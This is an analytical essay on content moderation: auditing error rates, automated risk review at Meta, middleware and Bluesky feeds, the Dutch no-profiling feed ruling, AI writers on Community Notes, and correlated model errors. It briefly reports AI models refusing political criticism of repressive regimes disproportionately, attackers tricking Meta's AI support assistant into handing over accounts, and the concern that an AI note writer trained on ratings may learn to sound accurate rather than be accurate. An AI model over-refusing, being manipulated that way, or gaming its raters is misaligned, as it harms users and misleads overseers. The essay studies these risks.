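A critic could object that judging the whole system means sacrificing particular people for a good average. In an invented example, a platform removes a million posts, and 95% of the removals are correct. But 20,000 of the removed posts are by people reporting threats against themselves, and half of those removals are wrong. Because only about 4% of the other removals are wrong, the average looks respectable even though the platform has wrongly removed 10,000 posts by people under threat. A rule can be neutral on paper and still affect groups very differently, as the Dangerous Speech Project's *Content Moderation Needs Auditing at Scale Starting with Israel and Palestine* argues, using the example of American drug laws, which have put Black people in prison far more often.

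Defenders of the systems view can reply that the remedy is more detailed measurement. Agarwal and colleagues would run their check separately for each rule, language, market and model version, and they warn against combining the results. But someone must first think of the right groups, and while a platform knows which language a post is in, it may not know that the author is a journalist or a victim of stalking. Agarwal and colleagues also say that their method cannot detect discrimination and that it protects people less if they rarely appeal.

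Individual rights have a similar weakness. Griffin (2023) argues in *Rethinking rights in social media governance* that a legal regime centred on them cannot adequately deal with discriminatory moderation. The reporter can see that the platform removed her post, but not that it removes half of all posts like hers.

The reporter's post also broke no rule, so she should get it back even if the platform has the lowest error rate in the industry. Douek treats single errors as possible warnings of a deeper failure, which is a good reason to study them, but the reporter deserves a correction whether or not anyone learns from it. Douek is persuasive when she says appeals will not make a platform accountable. Her argument for spending less on them is weaker, because auditors also rely on appeals, as Agarwal and colleagues did when they counted reversals.

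### When software reviews the risks

The systems view relies on people who examine a design before millions of users encounter it, but a company can automate that job too. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of the privacy and societal risks of new features and product changes. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change before launch. Under the new process, a product team would usually fill in a questionnaire and receive an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm that it had met those requirements.

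Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle novel and complex ones, and that it audited the automated decisions. Documents NPR had seen suggested that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas such as risks to young people and violent content. In October 2025 Meta laid off employees in its risk organisation. Business Insider reported that an internal memo attributed the cuts to the company's progress in replacing manual reviews with a more automated process.

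Many product changes are trivial, and a team that moves a button doesn't need a meeting with a privacy expert. With software, every team can also answer the same questions, whereas a busy reviewer may forget to ask one. The automated review is a system with an error rate, so Douek's questions apply to it too. The most serious mistake would be to classify a dangerous change as low-risk, because no person would then look at it. Meta could estimate how often this happens by having experts check a random sample of the low-risk cases, and could publish the result. In the EU, Meta must assess critical features before launch and undergo a yearly audit, however it organises its internal reviews.

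Even with a good sample, a check cannot reveal a misreading that it shares with the system it checks. Meta's tests of its moderation models have the same limitation. If similar models enforce the rules, help measure the results and review new products, the same misreading could affect all three tasks.

The questionnaire also weakens the separation that Douek recommends, because the people who describe the risks are the ones who want to launch the product. They may answer every question honestly and still miss a danger they haven't thought of, and the software can only assess what they tell it.

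## The case for giving control to users and communities

Audits and risk assessments leave each platform in charge of its own feed, and some critics would rather share out that power. They argue that a bad ranking rule does so much damage because it applies to everyone on the platform. If users could choose who filters and ranks the posts they see, a service's mistake would mainly affect the people who had chosen it, and they could switch to another. The woman in Loi and Spielkamp's example, who misses evenings out because her social network's algorithm maximises her screen time, could change the algorithm without leaving the network.

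### Middleware

In 2020 a Stanford University group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed giving users control through middleware, meaning independent services that filter, label or rank posts on a user's behalf. The platform would still store posts and connect people, but it would have to let these services plug into it. Users might choose a ranking made by a newspaper or a filter run by a parents' group.

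Fukuyama and colleagues worried mainly about political power. They thought a company that could sway an election through its feed was a danger to democracy, whatever its owners intended. Breaking it up might only let another company become dominant, because people join the network their friends use. Middleware would reduce the company's power without handing it to a government.

On the invented platform, a press-freedom group could offer a ranking service that recognises when people are sharing threats made against them. Its subscribers would see the reporter's screenshot even if the platform ranked it low. But the service couldn't help once the platform had deleted the post, so middleware spreads control over ranking much more easily than control over removals. Somebody also has to pay for the service. And a good ranking may need data about what a user's friends post and read, which those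 friends may not want an outside company to have.

### Feeds and labels on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network built on an open protocol, comes closest to middleware in practice. Anyone with a server can run a custom feed. When a user opens one, Bluesky's software requests an ordered list of post identifiers from the operator's server, then fetches and displays the posts. The operator can use a rule as simple as "every post that mentions lichen" or a machine-learning model that ranks posts for each reader. Users can keep several feeds and switch between them with a tap.

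On Bluesky, labelling services work separately from feeds. An operator attaches labels such as "spoiler" or "harassment" to posts or accounts, and each subscriber decides whether the app should ignore a label, show a warning or hide the post. Bluesky's own moderation service stays on for everyone who uses the official app, and the company can remove a post or account from its servers. Journalists running a labelling service could use a label to tell readers that a reporter shared a threat as evidence, but they couldn't restore her post if Bluesky's staff took it down.

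### The right to a feed without profiling

European law gives users a narrower choice, limited to rankings that the platform itself supplies. Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain in their terms the main criteria their recommendation systems use and why some matter more than others. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* explains that where a platform offers several rankings, users must be able to select and change their preferred one directly and easily. Article 38 adds that very large platforms must offer at least one option for each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling, which means using personal data to predict things like a person's interests. A chronological feed of the accounts someone follows would qualify.

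Meta offered such a feed on Facebook and Instagram, but it was hard to find, and the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever the user closed and reopened them. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta shortly before the country's parliamentary election. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that the automatic reset was a "dark pattern", a design that undermines users' choices, according to Golunova's *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* (2025).

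The court's reasoning, which Fabbri (2026) sets out in *Ineffective by design*, was that someone who moves from one part of an app to another has not deliberately gone back to profiling. Making her choose again every time leads to choice fatigue and infringes her autonomy. The court gave Meta two weeks to do two things for Dutch users:

- keep their choice when they move around the platform or reopen it;
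- make the option directly and easily accessible in several places, including Facebook's home page and the Reels video sections of both platforms.

Each day of delay would cost €100,000, up to €5 million.

Meta replied that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the election. It won a suspension until the end of December and made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. Roughly 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March. On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld both orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta no longer disputed in the appeal that it had broken the DSA, and the argument was mostly about urgency and penalties. CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* reported that Meta still said it was confident that it complied with the law and would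 fight the point in full proceedings.

Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check how the lower courts applied the law but won't reassess the facts. Fabbri thinks that if Meta wins, the Dutch feed may go back to the version used in the rest of the EU. In August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) said that the company now appeared to be complying with all the orders. The group had tested the apps for months, but it often couldn't tell whether a missing option was a bug, an experiment or a breach, because Meta released the changes in stages and showed different designs to different users.

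The orders leave Meta one way to discourage people from choosing the other feed. Bits of Freedom complained that switching to it removed essential functions from the app, but made no legal claim about this, so the courts did not order a remedy. A platform could therefore make the other feed easy to find and save the user's choice, but still make the app worse for people who choose it.

### How many people switch

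There is no good public figure for how many people change their feed when they can. The European Commission is the main enforcer of the rule that gives users the option of a feed without profiling. In August 2025 it invited bids for research on several questions, including how often users switch to such a feed.

The claim that choice reduces reach depends heavily on the answer. If 3% of users switched (an invented figure), the company's default ranking would still determine what the other 97% see. But a low figure from before the Dutch ruling would be hard to interpret, since people may have stayed with the profiled feed because they liked it or because the alternative kept disappearing. Meta could help settle this by publishing the Dutch switching rate before and after January 2026, alongside the rate in a country where the design didn't change.

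Users also influence a profiled feed without changing any settings. Leerssen (2020) points out in *The Soap Box as a Black Box* that they help determine its contents by what they post, follow and click. But this gives them little control, because what they do in the moment can differ from what they would have chosen beforehand. A teenager who scrolls until three in the morning signals that she wants more videos, even if at dinner she would have chosen to stop earlier.

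### How Community Notes finds agreement

People who never change a setting can still benefit from other users' work. In X's Community Notes scheme, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X began the scheme as a pilot in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar ones.

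A simple majority vote would let whichever political side had more raters win. X instead uses a method called matrix factorisation, which looks for hidden patterns in who gave which rating to what. In its basic form, the model predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = μ + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The ratings count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The general mean, μ, is a baseline for all ratings. The rater term is high for someone who finds almost everything helpful, so her approval is weaker evidence about any particular note. The viewpoint factors account for approval that comes from taking sides. The note term measures the note's remaining appeal to people regardless of their viewpoint, and a note appears publicly only if this term is high enough.

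The program estimates each rater's viewpoint from the ratings, without being told which side anyone is on. It chooses the values that minimize the squared errors in predicting those ratings, plus a penalty for large values. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that a rater's viewpoint factor closely matches her politics, with negative values on the left and positive ones on the right.

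Suppose someone claims that the reporter faked the threat against her, and volunteers propose three notes. Half the raters have a viewpoint of −1 and the other half +1. The general mean is 0.30, and the rater terms are all zero. A note needs a note term of at least 0.40, the threshold in X's published basic model. The table leaves out the penalty to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Proposed note | Rating from −1 | Rating from +1 | Note's viewpoint | Note term | Appears? |
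|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the police report | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Same link, with a dig at the poster | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Same link, with an insult to the poster's party | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.20 | No |

For the insulting note, the predicted rating from raters on the −1 side is 0.30 + 0.20 + (−1 × −0.50) = 1. For raters on the +1 side, it is 0.30 + 0.20 + (1 × −0.50) = 0. Both predictions match the actual ratings. The note term stays at 0.20 however many people are on each side, so if 90 of 100 raters were on the −1 side, the note would have 90% approval and still not appear.

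The penalty matters when only one side has rated a note. If all the ratings so far are 1s from the −1 side, the note could be good, partisan or a mixture of the two. X's published settings penalise large note terms about five times as heavily as large viewpoint factors, so the best fit is a note term of only about 0.12 and a viewpoint of −0.58, and the note has to wait for approval from the other side. Li and Bakker add that the penalty also holds back notes with few ratings, which have too little data to outweigh it.

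Requiring both sides to agree on a note protects against partisan pile-ons, but a correct note will stay hidden if one side refuses to accept it, and a false one could appear if it fooled both. Still, the results so far are encouraging. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. X's users wrote those notes without official AI writers.

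### AI writers, human raters

Volunteers write too few notes and often write them too late. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that language models write notes alongside people, but that only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. People outside X can run AI writers, and X labels the notes they produce as written by AI.

Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, describe the rules for AI note writers. A new AI writer has to pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes before raters see any of its work. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, at least 98% must pass an abuse classifier, and enough must score well on a model that detects opinion and failure to address the post's claims. After that, the writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes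 that people rate helpful minus the share they rate unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers have an average hit rate of about 1.4%.

SpaceXAI also runs its own AI writer, the Community Writer, under the same rules, and has published its code. In four weeks of June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared publicly, but its notes received only 22% of ratings. On posts where it and another writer both proposed a note that stayed up for rating, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

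AI also added notes to posts that had none from people. Of the posts with a public note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% only from people. The number of notes appearing each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, although other changes on X may have contributed. These are X's own figures, but it publishes its notes and ratings, so outsiders can check many of the figures.

Speed has improved less than the Community Writer's lead suggests. AI writers can work only on posts that enough users have questioned, and the median post in the largest stream of such posts was already about three hours old. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of data from September 2025 to March 2026 by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, found that raters took a median of 6.0 hours to reach a verdict on AI notes and 6.3 hours on human ones, enough time for a false post to reach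 most of its audience.

### Whether the machines write better notes

The R Street Institute found that 18.0% of AI notes appeared publicly, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But when Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months, 13.1% of its 1,614 notes appeared, compared with 18.0% of the human notes on the same posts.

The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. R Street Institute compared notes across the whole platform, where people can write notes on any post but AI writers see only posts that users have already flagged. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, human notes did twice as well as R Street Institute's average for humans, which suggests that it was easier to get a note onto those posts. Li and Bakker's AI writer also tended to submit its notes later than people did. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first and had more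 time to collect ratings.

When the researchers compared individual ratings, the AI notes did slightly better. Centrist raters scored them about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and the researchers' equation implies a disadvantage among raters with a viewpoint score above about 0.55, well to the right. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same score 71% of the time and preferred the AI note in 54% of the remaining cases.

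Raters often thought the AI notes were unnecessary. In R Street Institute's count, raters gave "Note not needed" as a reason in 51% of unhelpful ratings for AI notes, compared with 42% for human notes. One AI note correctly stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. AI writers can also mistake a joke for a factual claim. A note with this kind of mistake does little harm because raters can reject it, but software that removed the joke would have silenced its author.

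### More work for users

Choosing a feed, checking who runs it and subscribing to labellers all take time, and are hardest for people with demanding jobs or little technical confidence. The court in Amsterdam recognised a small version of this problem when it objected to choice fatigue. A company could also use the existence of choice as an excuse, telling a user who complains about her feed that she should have picked another.

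Supporters of middleware can answer that users need to choose only once if the platform remembers their choice, and that they can rely on a group they already trust. People choose newspapers in the same way, and few check how the newsroom works. But the default still matters for users who never choose, so user control works better alongside platform duties than in place of them.

Community Notes also depends on a small minority of active users. By March 2026, 1.4 million people had enrolled, according to X's data, on a platform with hundreds of millions of users. Most proposed notes, including 71.5% of those by AI, were still waiting for enough ratings or agreement. Adding writers doesn't solve a shortage of raters, although AI notes require less rating work for each one made public. R Street Institute calculated that it took 304 ratings for each public AI note, compared with 908 for each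 public human note.

### People who didn't choose

A user's filter protects only that user. If a man posts a reporter's home address, she can subscribe to a labeller that hides his posts from her, but his followers can still read the address and turn up at her house. Labels can also harm the people they are applied to. If a popular labeller marked the reporter's account as fake news, its subscribers could unfollow her, and she could not remove the label herself. She could appeal to the operator, who might be one volunteer with no time to answer.

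Bluesky partly addresses this by keeping a set of common rules and letting users add their own preferences. The common rules cover threats, home addresses and child abuse material, while users decide about spoilers, rudeness or political news. This seems right for the worst cases, but someone at the company must still set the common rules and the thresholds for enforcing them. The reporter's screenshot was removed under a rule of this kind, against violent threats, and a choice of feeds would not have prevented that.

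### Another machine in charge

Users who leave one company's algorithm may end up relying on another company's model. Many middleware services would probably use language models. If most of them bought the same one, its mistakes would affect all their users, who would believe they had chosen different services.

The writing of Community Notes has already become much more concentrated. A Tow Center analysis reported in Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes that appeared each day. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of those that appeared in the first three weeks of May 2026. By June, the Community Writer, which is run by the company that owns the platform, accounted for more than half on its own.

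X responds that people still decide which notes appear. Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge of the product, told Indicator that users clearly value the AI notes. Users have power over these notes that they don't have over an ordinary ranked feed. Raters can reject any of them, and a politically slanted note will usually fail because the other side won't approve it. Anyone who dislikes the Community Writer can write a better note or build a rival from its published code.

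But software makes many choices before raters see anything. In June, the largest stream contained about 683,000 posts, and a model that predicts which posts will earn a public note discarded 83% of them. The Community Writer drafted notes for about 77,000 posts. After further automatic checks, it submitted notes on about 9,000, and 946 of those posts ended up with a public note. Most of the discarded posts were presumably harmless, but raters cannot vote for a note that the software never submitted, although a person can still write one. The Community Writer also deletes its own notes, after as few as three ratings, if another model predicts that they will fail.

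X has involved people earlier in some cases. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes collaborative notes, in which a language model drafts a note and human contributors rate the draft. That gives people more influence over the wording.

A harder problem is that SpaceXAI trains the Community Writer on past ratings, so it learns to write what raters approve of. This training should make its notes accurate if raters check the sources, but could make them only sound accurate if raters mostly reward a neutral tone and a link to a respected news site. In Li and Bakker's study, raters who criticised a note called it incorrect about as often when AI had written it as when a person had, which is mildly reassuring. A much better test would be to have experts check a random sample of the AI notes that appeared, as researchers did with the vaccine notes.

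## Do machines make fewer mistakes, or different ones?

Checking a random sample shows how often a system is wrong, but not whether its mistakes are spread over many people or repeatedly affect the same few. Two systems with similar error rates can differ greatly in this respect.

In an invented example, a million users each publish three posts, none of which breaks a rule. Human reviewers wrongly remove 5% of the posts, and their mistakes are independent, so a user who has lost one post is no more likely than anyone else to lose another. A model wrongly removes only 4%, but all those posts are in a dialect that 40,000 of the users write in.

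| Posts a user wrongly loses | Users, with human reviewers | Users, with the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 857,375 | 960,000 |
| One | 135,375 | 0 |
| Two | 7,125 | 0 |
| All three | 125 | 40,000 |
| Total mistakes | 150,000 | 120,000 |

The chance that reviewers wrongly remove all three of someone's posts is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000, which comes to 125 people. The model makes 30,000 fewer mistakes and affects fewer users, but it wrongly removes all three posts for 320 times as many people. If the platform closed an account after three removals, the reviewers would wrongly close 125 accounts and the model 40,000.

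The difference comes from how correlated the mistakes are. A model with a 4% error rate and independent mistakes would silence only 64 people. A model can also do serious damage even if it judges some posts in a dialect correctly. Suppose 50,000 users write in the dialect, and the model wrongly removes 60% of their posts and about 1% of everyone else's. It still makes 120,000 mistakes, and about 10,800 people lose everything they posted.

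Real reviewers' mistakes aren't fully independent either. They work from the same guidelines, and if none of them understands the dialect, they may all misread it. A fair comparison has to measure the pattern of mistakes for both reviewers and machines.

### The Algorithmic Leviathan

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman explain why the pattern matters in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), which is mainly about hiring and lending. They begin by arguing that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but a rejected applicant has no general right to be judged by sensible criteria, and she can apply elsewhere.

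If thousands of employers use software with the same quirk, an applicant rejected because of that quirk has nowhere else to apply. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of so many opportunities requires a justification, and an arbitrary criterion can't provide one. The wrong is more serious when more decision-makers use the system and when what they withhold matters more.

Software can pick up such quirks by accident. One program that appeared to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans had learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which an ambulance's scanner stamped on its images. Patients who came by ambulance were more likely to have pneumonia. Companies that train different models on the same data can end up with the same quirk, so Creel and Hellman doubt that breaking up a monopoly would always be enough.

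A large platform is like the whole job market in their argument, because its model replaces thousands of people who would have made different mistakes. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the Oversight Board has also expressed concern about systematic errors affecting millions of people. The entry classes the harm as potential.

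### A reply from the job market

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think such fears are exaggerated. Suppose three people apply to two firms with one job each. If both firms rank the applicants with the same software, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up. If they use different software, two people still get jobs and one doesn't. Sharing an algorithm can change who misses out, but how many do depends on the number of jobs.

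They concede that this changes if each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. More people would then find work if the firms used different algorithms, because each applicant would have several separate chances to pass.

Moderation is much more like the second case. A platform has no fixed number of posts that may stay up, so removing the reporter's screenshot doesn't make room for anyone else's. Hedden and Raghavan's main reply therefore doesn't answer Creel and Hellman's objection to a single moderation model.

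They also argue that discrimination may be easier to find and fix when all decisions depend on one algorithm. This point does carry over, and it supports the engineers' case for consistency. Clustered mistakes may even be better than scattered ones if somebody finds them quickly.

Losing a post is also usually less serious than being unable to find work. If one platform silences a user, she can join another, although she may leave her customers and friends behind. She would be worse off if every platform made the same mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested whether systems that share a model tend to fail the same people, and found mixed results. How developers adapted the shared model made a significant difference, so two platforms could build on the same model and still make mistakes about different users.

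*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show that several decision-makers who adopt the same algorithm can make worse decisions as a group, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods they used before. The result concerns decision-makers choosing from the same set of options, such as job applicants, so it doesn't automatically apply to decisions about posts.

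### Spreading the mistakes around

Creel and Hellman recommend introducing randomness. Several models can be equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people, so a company could keep several good models and pick one at random for each decision.

Suppose the platform in the invented example has ten models, each of which misreads a different dialect with 40,000 users. Each of these 400,000 people then has a 1 in 10 chance of losing any given post. The models still make 120,000 mistakes in total, but only about 400 people lose all three posts, compared with 40,000 under a single model.

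However, about 108,000 people would lose at least one post, so the platform would wrong many more people slightly to greatly reduce the number it wrongs severely. It would also give up the consistency that defenders of automation value. A spammer could keep reposting a message until it reached a lenient model. If all ten models were trained on data with too little of the same dialect, they might all misread it, and choosing between them at random would not help.

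### What happened when reviewers went home

When the pandemic reduced the number of reviewers in 2020, YouTube let software remove more videos without a human check. It said it accepted more wrongful removals to keep harmful videos off the site. It removed about 11.4 million videos between April and June, compared with about 6.1 million in the previous three months. Facebook also had fewer reviewers, and acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury.

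YouTube risked removing too much, while Facebook left up posts that reviewers would normally have caught. This difference reflects the companies' choices at least as much as their software, but it shows why machines have no single error rate.

### Whose posts the models misread

Older software made mistakes that varied with dialect. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) reports a 2019 finding that leading toxicity detectors, programs that score how offensive a text is, were 1.5 times as likely to flag posts by Black writers. The difference was greater for posts in African American English.

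A ratio of 1.5 is far from the total failure in the invented example, but its effect compounds over several posts. If a platform removed everything these programs flagged, and mistakes were otherwise independent, someone whose risk was 1.5 times as high on each post would be about 3.4 times as likely to have three posts in a row wrongly removed (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5).

The human labels that such tests treat as correct are often doubtful too. Kiritchenko and colleagues mention a study that questioned 10–15% of the labels in two widely used datasets. A test against labels like these can't reliably distinguish a system that errs on 4% of posts from one that errs on 5%.

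Language models use context better than older detectors do, but they often score the same text differently. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven moderation systems, including language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. They varied which of 125 groups the sentences mentioned to see how changing only the group affected the scores. Different systems often gave the same sentence very different hate speech scores, and these differences were much larger for some groups than for others.

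If platforms use different models, disagreement between the models gives users some protection, because a post that one platform removes may survive on another. But it also means a company can change which users it wrongs by switching supplier, even if its rules and average accuracy stay the same. Newer models have replaced those in the study, and the study's artificial sentences are simpler than the posts people write.

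Models from different companies can also share a bias. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026) describes research that the Oversight Board published in July 2026 on models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. The models refused requests for political criticism more than twice as often when it concerned repressive regimes as when it concerned more democratic ones. The Board called this "censorship by proxy".

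A model that refuses to write a satirical poem about a dictator may still allow one that someone else has posted. But if the same tendency appeared in moderation, dissidents could lose their posts on several platforms at once, much as Creel and Hellman feared for job applicants.

### Journalists who have to name armed groups

The evidence that mistakes cluster outside English comes mostly from complaints. *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (Hamit, 2026) describes 3,520 cases that people submitted to the Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh between 2021 and 2025. About a third were account suspensions. The researchers could identify a policy violation in only 32.5% of the cases.

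When Meta gave a reason for a restriction, it cited its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals in 57.2% of cases, and in 71.1% of cases involving journalists. One might expect this from a system that reacts to the names of armed groups, because a journalist covering a war can hardly avoid naming them. The reporter's screenshot was removed for much the same reason.

The cases can't show how much more often Meta wrongs Palestinian users than others, because people chose to submit them and there is no comparison group, such as Ukrainian journalists. Most also predate Meta's large shift to language models, so older software and human reviewers presumably made many of the decisions. The report doesn't conclude that Meta deliberately censored individuals.

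*The data makes it undeniable*, an opinion article in JNS, makes the opposite accusation, that Facebook suppresses Jewish and pro-Israel voices. Both groups could be right in some cases. A model that reacts to words about terrorism or antisemitism could remove posts from both sides that report on or condemn either. Finding out whether one group suffers more would require comparing similar posts from both, which collections of complaints from one side don't allow.

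### The error rates companies publish

Meta's published figures are much broader. According to Social Media Today, Meta put its enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. By the first half of 2026, the averages had reached about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so Instagram appears to have improved noticeably.

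Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that the company also disclosed more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram in that quarter. The total is at least 52.7 million, or more than 570,000 a day, which is still consistent with Meta's statement that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts.

The total could mean that 52.7 million people each lost one post or that 5.3 million people each lost ten. Meta would report the same precision in both cases.

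Human labelling also limits how accurate the precision figure can be, because Meta estimates it from samples that people check. A second labeller may check the same content, and a third may settle disagreements. This should remove many careless mistakes, but not misreadings that the labellers share. The figure covers most but not all enforcement actions on Facebook and Instagram.

The DSA's accuracy figures for each official EU language show only part of the pattern, since they leave out Arabic and don't separate the dialects of English. In its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, Meta notes that it couldn't always separate Facebook's figures from those of its other services.

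Precision also doesn't count the violations a system misses. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 150 accounts and 103 posts to Instagram as hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 11 accounts and 8 posts, about 7.5% of the total, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026). In 20 cases, Instagram replied that it didn't have the capacity to review the report.

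The ADL chose these items itself, and Meta had relaxed its rules in January 2025, so Instagram may have been right to leave some of them up. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a company by its precision alone.

### Accounts closed for alleged child exploitation

The pattern of mistakes matters even more when a platform closes accounts. In 2025 and 2026 many people, including some who wrote to the Oversight Board about its first case on an account ban, said Meta had closed their accounts for child sexual exploitation material they had never shared. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only to more AI.

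Nobody outside Meta knows how many of these closures were wrong. Some people who did share such material will deny it, but innocent users may not want to publicly dispute an accusation far worse than spamming.

Meta also has strong reasons to act quickly. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the American centre that collects them, according to Meta. More than 2 million of these concerned abuse images or videos that people had shared or re-shared. The number gives an idea of the scale, though a report isn't the same as an account closure.

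If one report in a thousand were mistaken (an invented rate), about 2,600 reports in three months would be wrong. Those errors would be enough to fill an internet forum with similar complaints, even though the system was right 99.9% of the time. Either an accurate system or a badly faulty one could therefore produce many complaints.

The pattern of wrongful closures could help show whether they have a common cause. They probably do if they rose sharply after a new model came out, or if many involved the same harmless picture. For instance, someone might have added the picture to a list of known abuse images by mistake, causing the software to flag it wherever it appeared. If the mistakes were scattered and involved different material, they would more likely be occasional errors by a system that is usually right. Meta has the dates and files needed to check this, and it could publish how many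 closures for child exploitation it later reversed, by week and by method of detection.

If a platform chooses to accept more wrongful suspensions for suspected child abuse, it should also spend more on finding them.

### What the case counts can't show

Repro Uncensored's counts are now often cited as evidence that the problem is growing, but press reports disagree about even the basic number. Some say the group recorded 657 cases on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026. Infobae says 657 was the total for all platforms, from 44 countries, and that 514 of these cases (about 78%) were on Meta's. Infobae's version is more likely to be right, since it explains both numbers.

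Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account removals and severe restrictions in 2025 and 81 in 2024, according to its earlier investigation with the Guardian. If the 514 "incidents" of 2026 include milder restrictions, part of the apparent rise comes from counting more kinds of cases.

Repro Uncensored collects cases through a reporting form and describes those it lists publicly as a selection, mainly about abortion, reproductive rights and civil rights. The count can rise as more people hear about the form, even if Meta makes no more mistakes than before. 7amleh similarly notes in its *Quarterly Report April* (2026) that a fall in its own data in June may reflect changes in how people report violations rather than fewer violations.

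A single campaign can also inflate a count of AI mistakes. Since late August 2026, Repro Uncensored has documented around 100 cases in which coordinated copyright complaints targeted Albanian activists, journalists and news organisations. People made those complaints, so counting the cases as AI mistakes would be misleading, even if software acted on the complaints.

The group's 514 cases are also very few compared with the 52.7 million wrongful removals that Meta reported for a single quarter. Researchers can't use them to estimate the error rate, but can use them to decide what to test. If organisations that give abortion advice keep losing their accounts in similar circumstances, researchers have good reason to test how the system treats posts containing such advice.

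### Mistakes that other people can trigger

Error rates are also a poor guide to how a program will handle people who deliberately try to cause mistakes. In 2018, researchers found that adding positive words such as "love" to an offensive post could fool a widely used toxicity detector, as Kiritchenko and colleagues recount. An ordinary sample of posts might contain very few such tricks, so the detector could do well on the sample and still fail whenever someone used one.

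The thefts of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant are a similar case. Attackers don't send random requests. Once they find one that works, they repeat it until the company notices. The assistant might therefore have done excellently in a test on a random sample of genuine requests and still been open to these thefts.

Human support staff might at least mention an odd request to a colleague. A company that replaces them with one AI assistant needs to test it against people trying to break it, and to limit how many accounts it can change before somebody checks.

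False copyright claims can exploit automated enforcement in the same way. The creator who wrote the JNS article says someone using an ordinary Gmail address claimed to be Disney and cost her the income from her Facebook page. She says Meta rejected her appeal within minutes. This is only one account, but anyone could repeat the method against another page.

### A test that would answer the question

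Meta says its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average. To find out whether they also make different ones, researchers would have to follow users as well as posts. Independent researchers with secure access to a platform's data could do it like this:

1. Choose users at random, with extra samples from small languages, dialects and groups that report many wrongful removals. Collect a month of their posts, including those that stayed up.
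2. Have the model and ordinary reviewers judge the same posts separately. The reviewers should have their usual time and information, so that the test compares the model with the people it would actually replace.
3. Ask experts who know the language and the subject to decide the right answers without seeing the earlier decisions. Record the cases where the experts disagree, because no system can fairly be called wrong about those.
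4. Count wrongful removals and missed violations for each group. Then count how many users suffered several mistakes, and compare this with the number that independent mistakes would produce.
5. Run a separate test in which skilled people try to cause mistakes, and repeat everything when the company changes its model.

Researchers wouldn't need a huge sample to detect a pattern as extreme as the one in the invented example. Among 1,000 randomly chosen users with three lawful posts each, the model would silence about 40, while the reviewers would probably silence none. Real wrongful removals are much rarer, so researchers would also need a separate sample of users who had lost at least one post, and would have to allow for this when calculating the rates.

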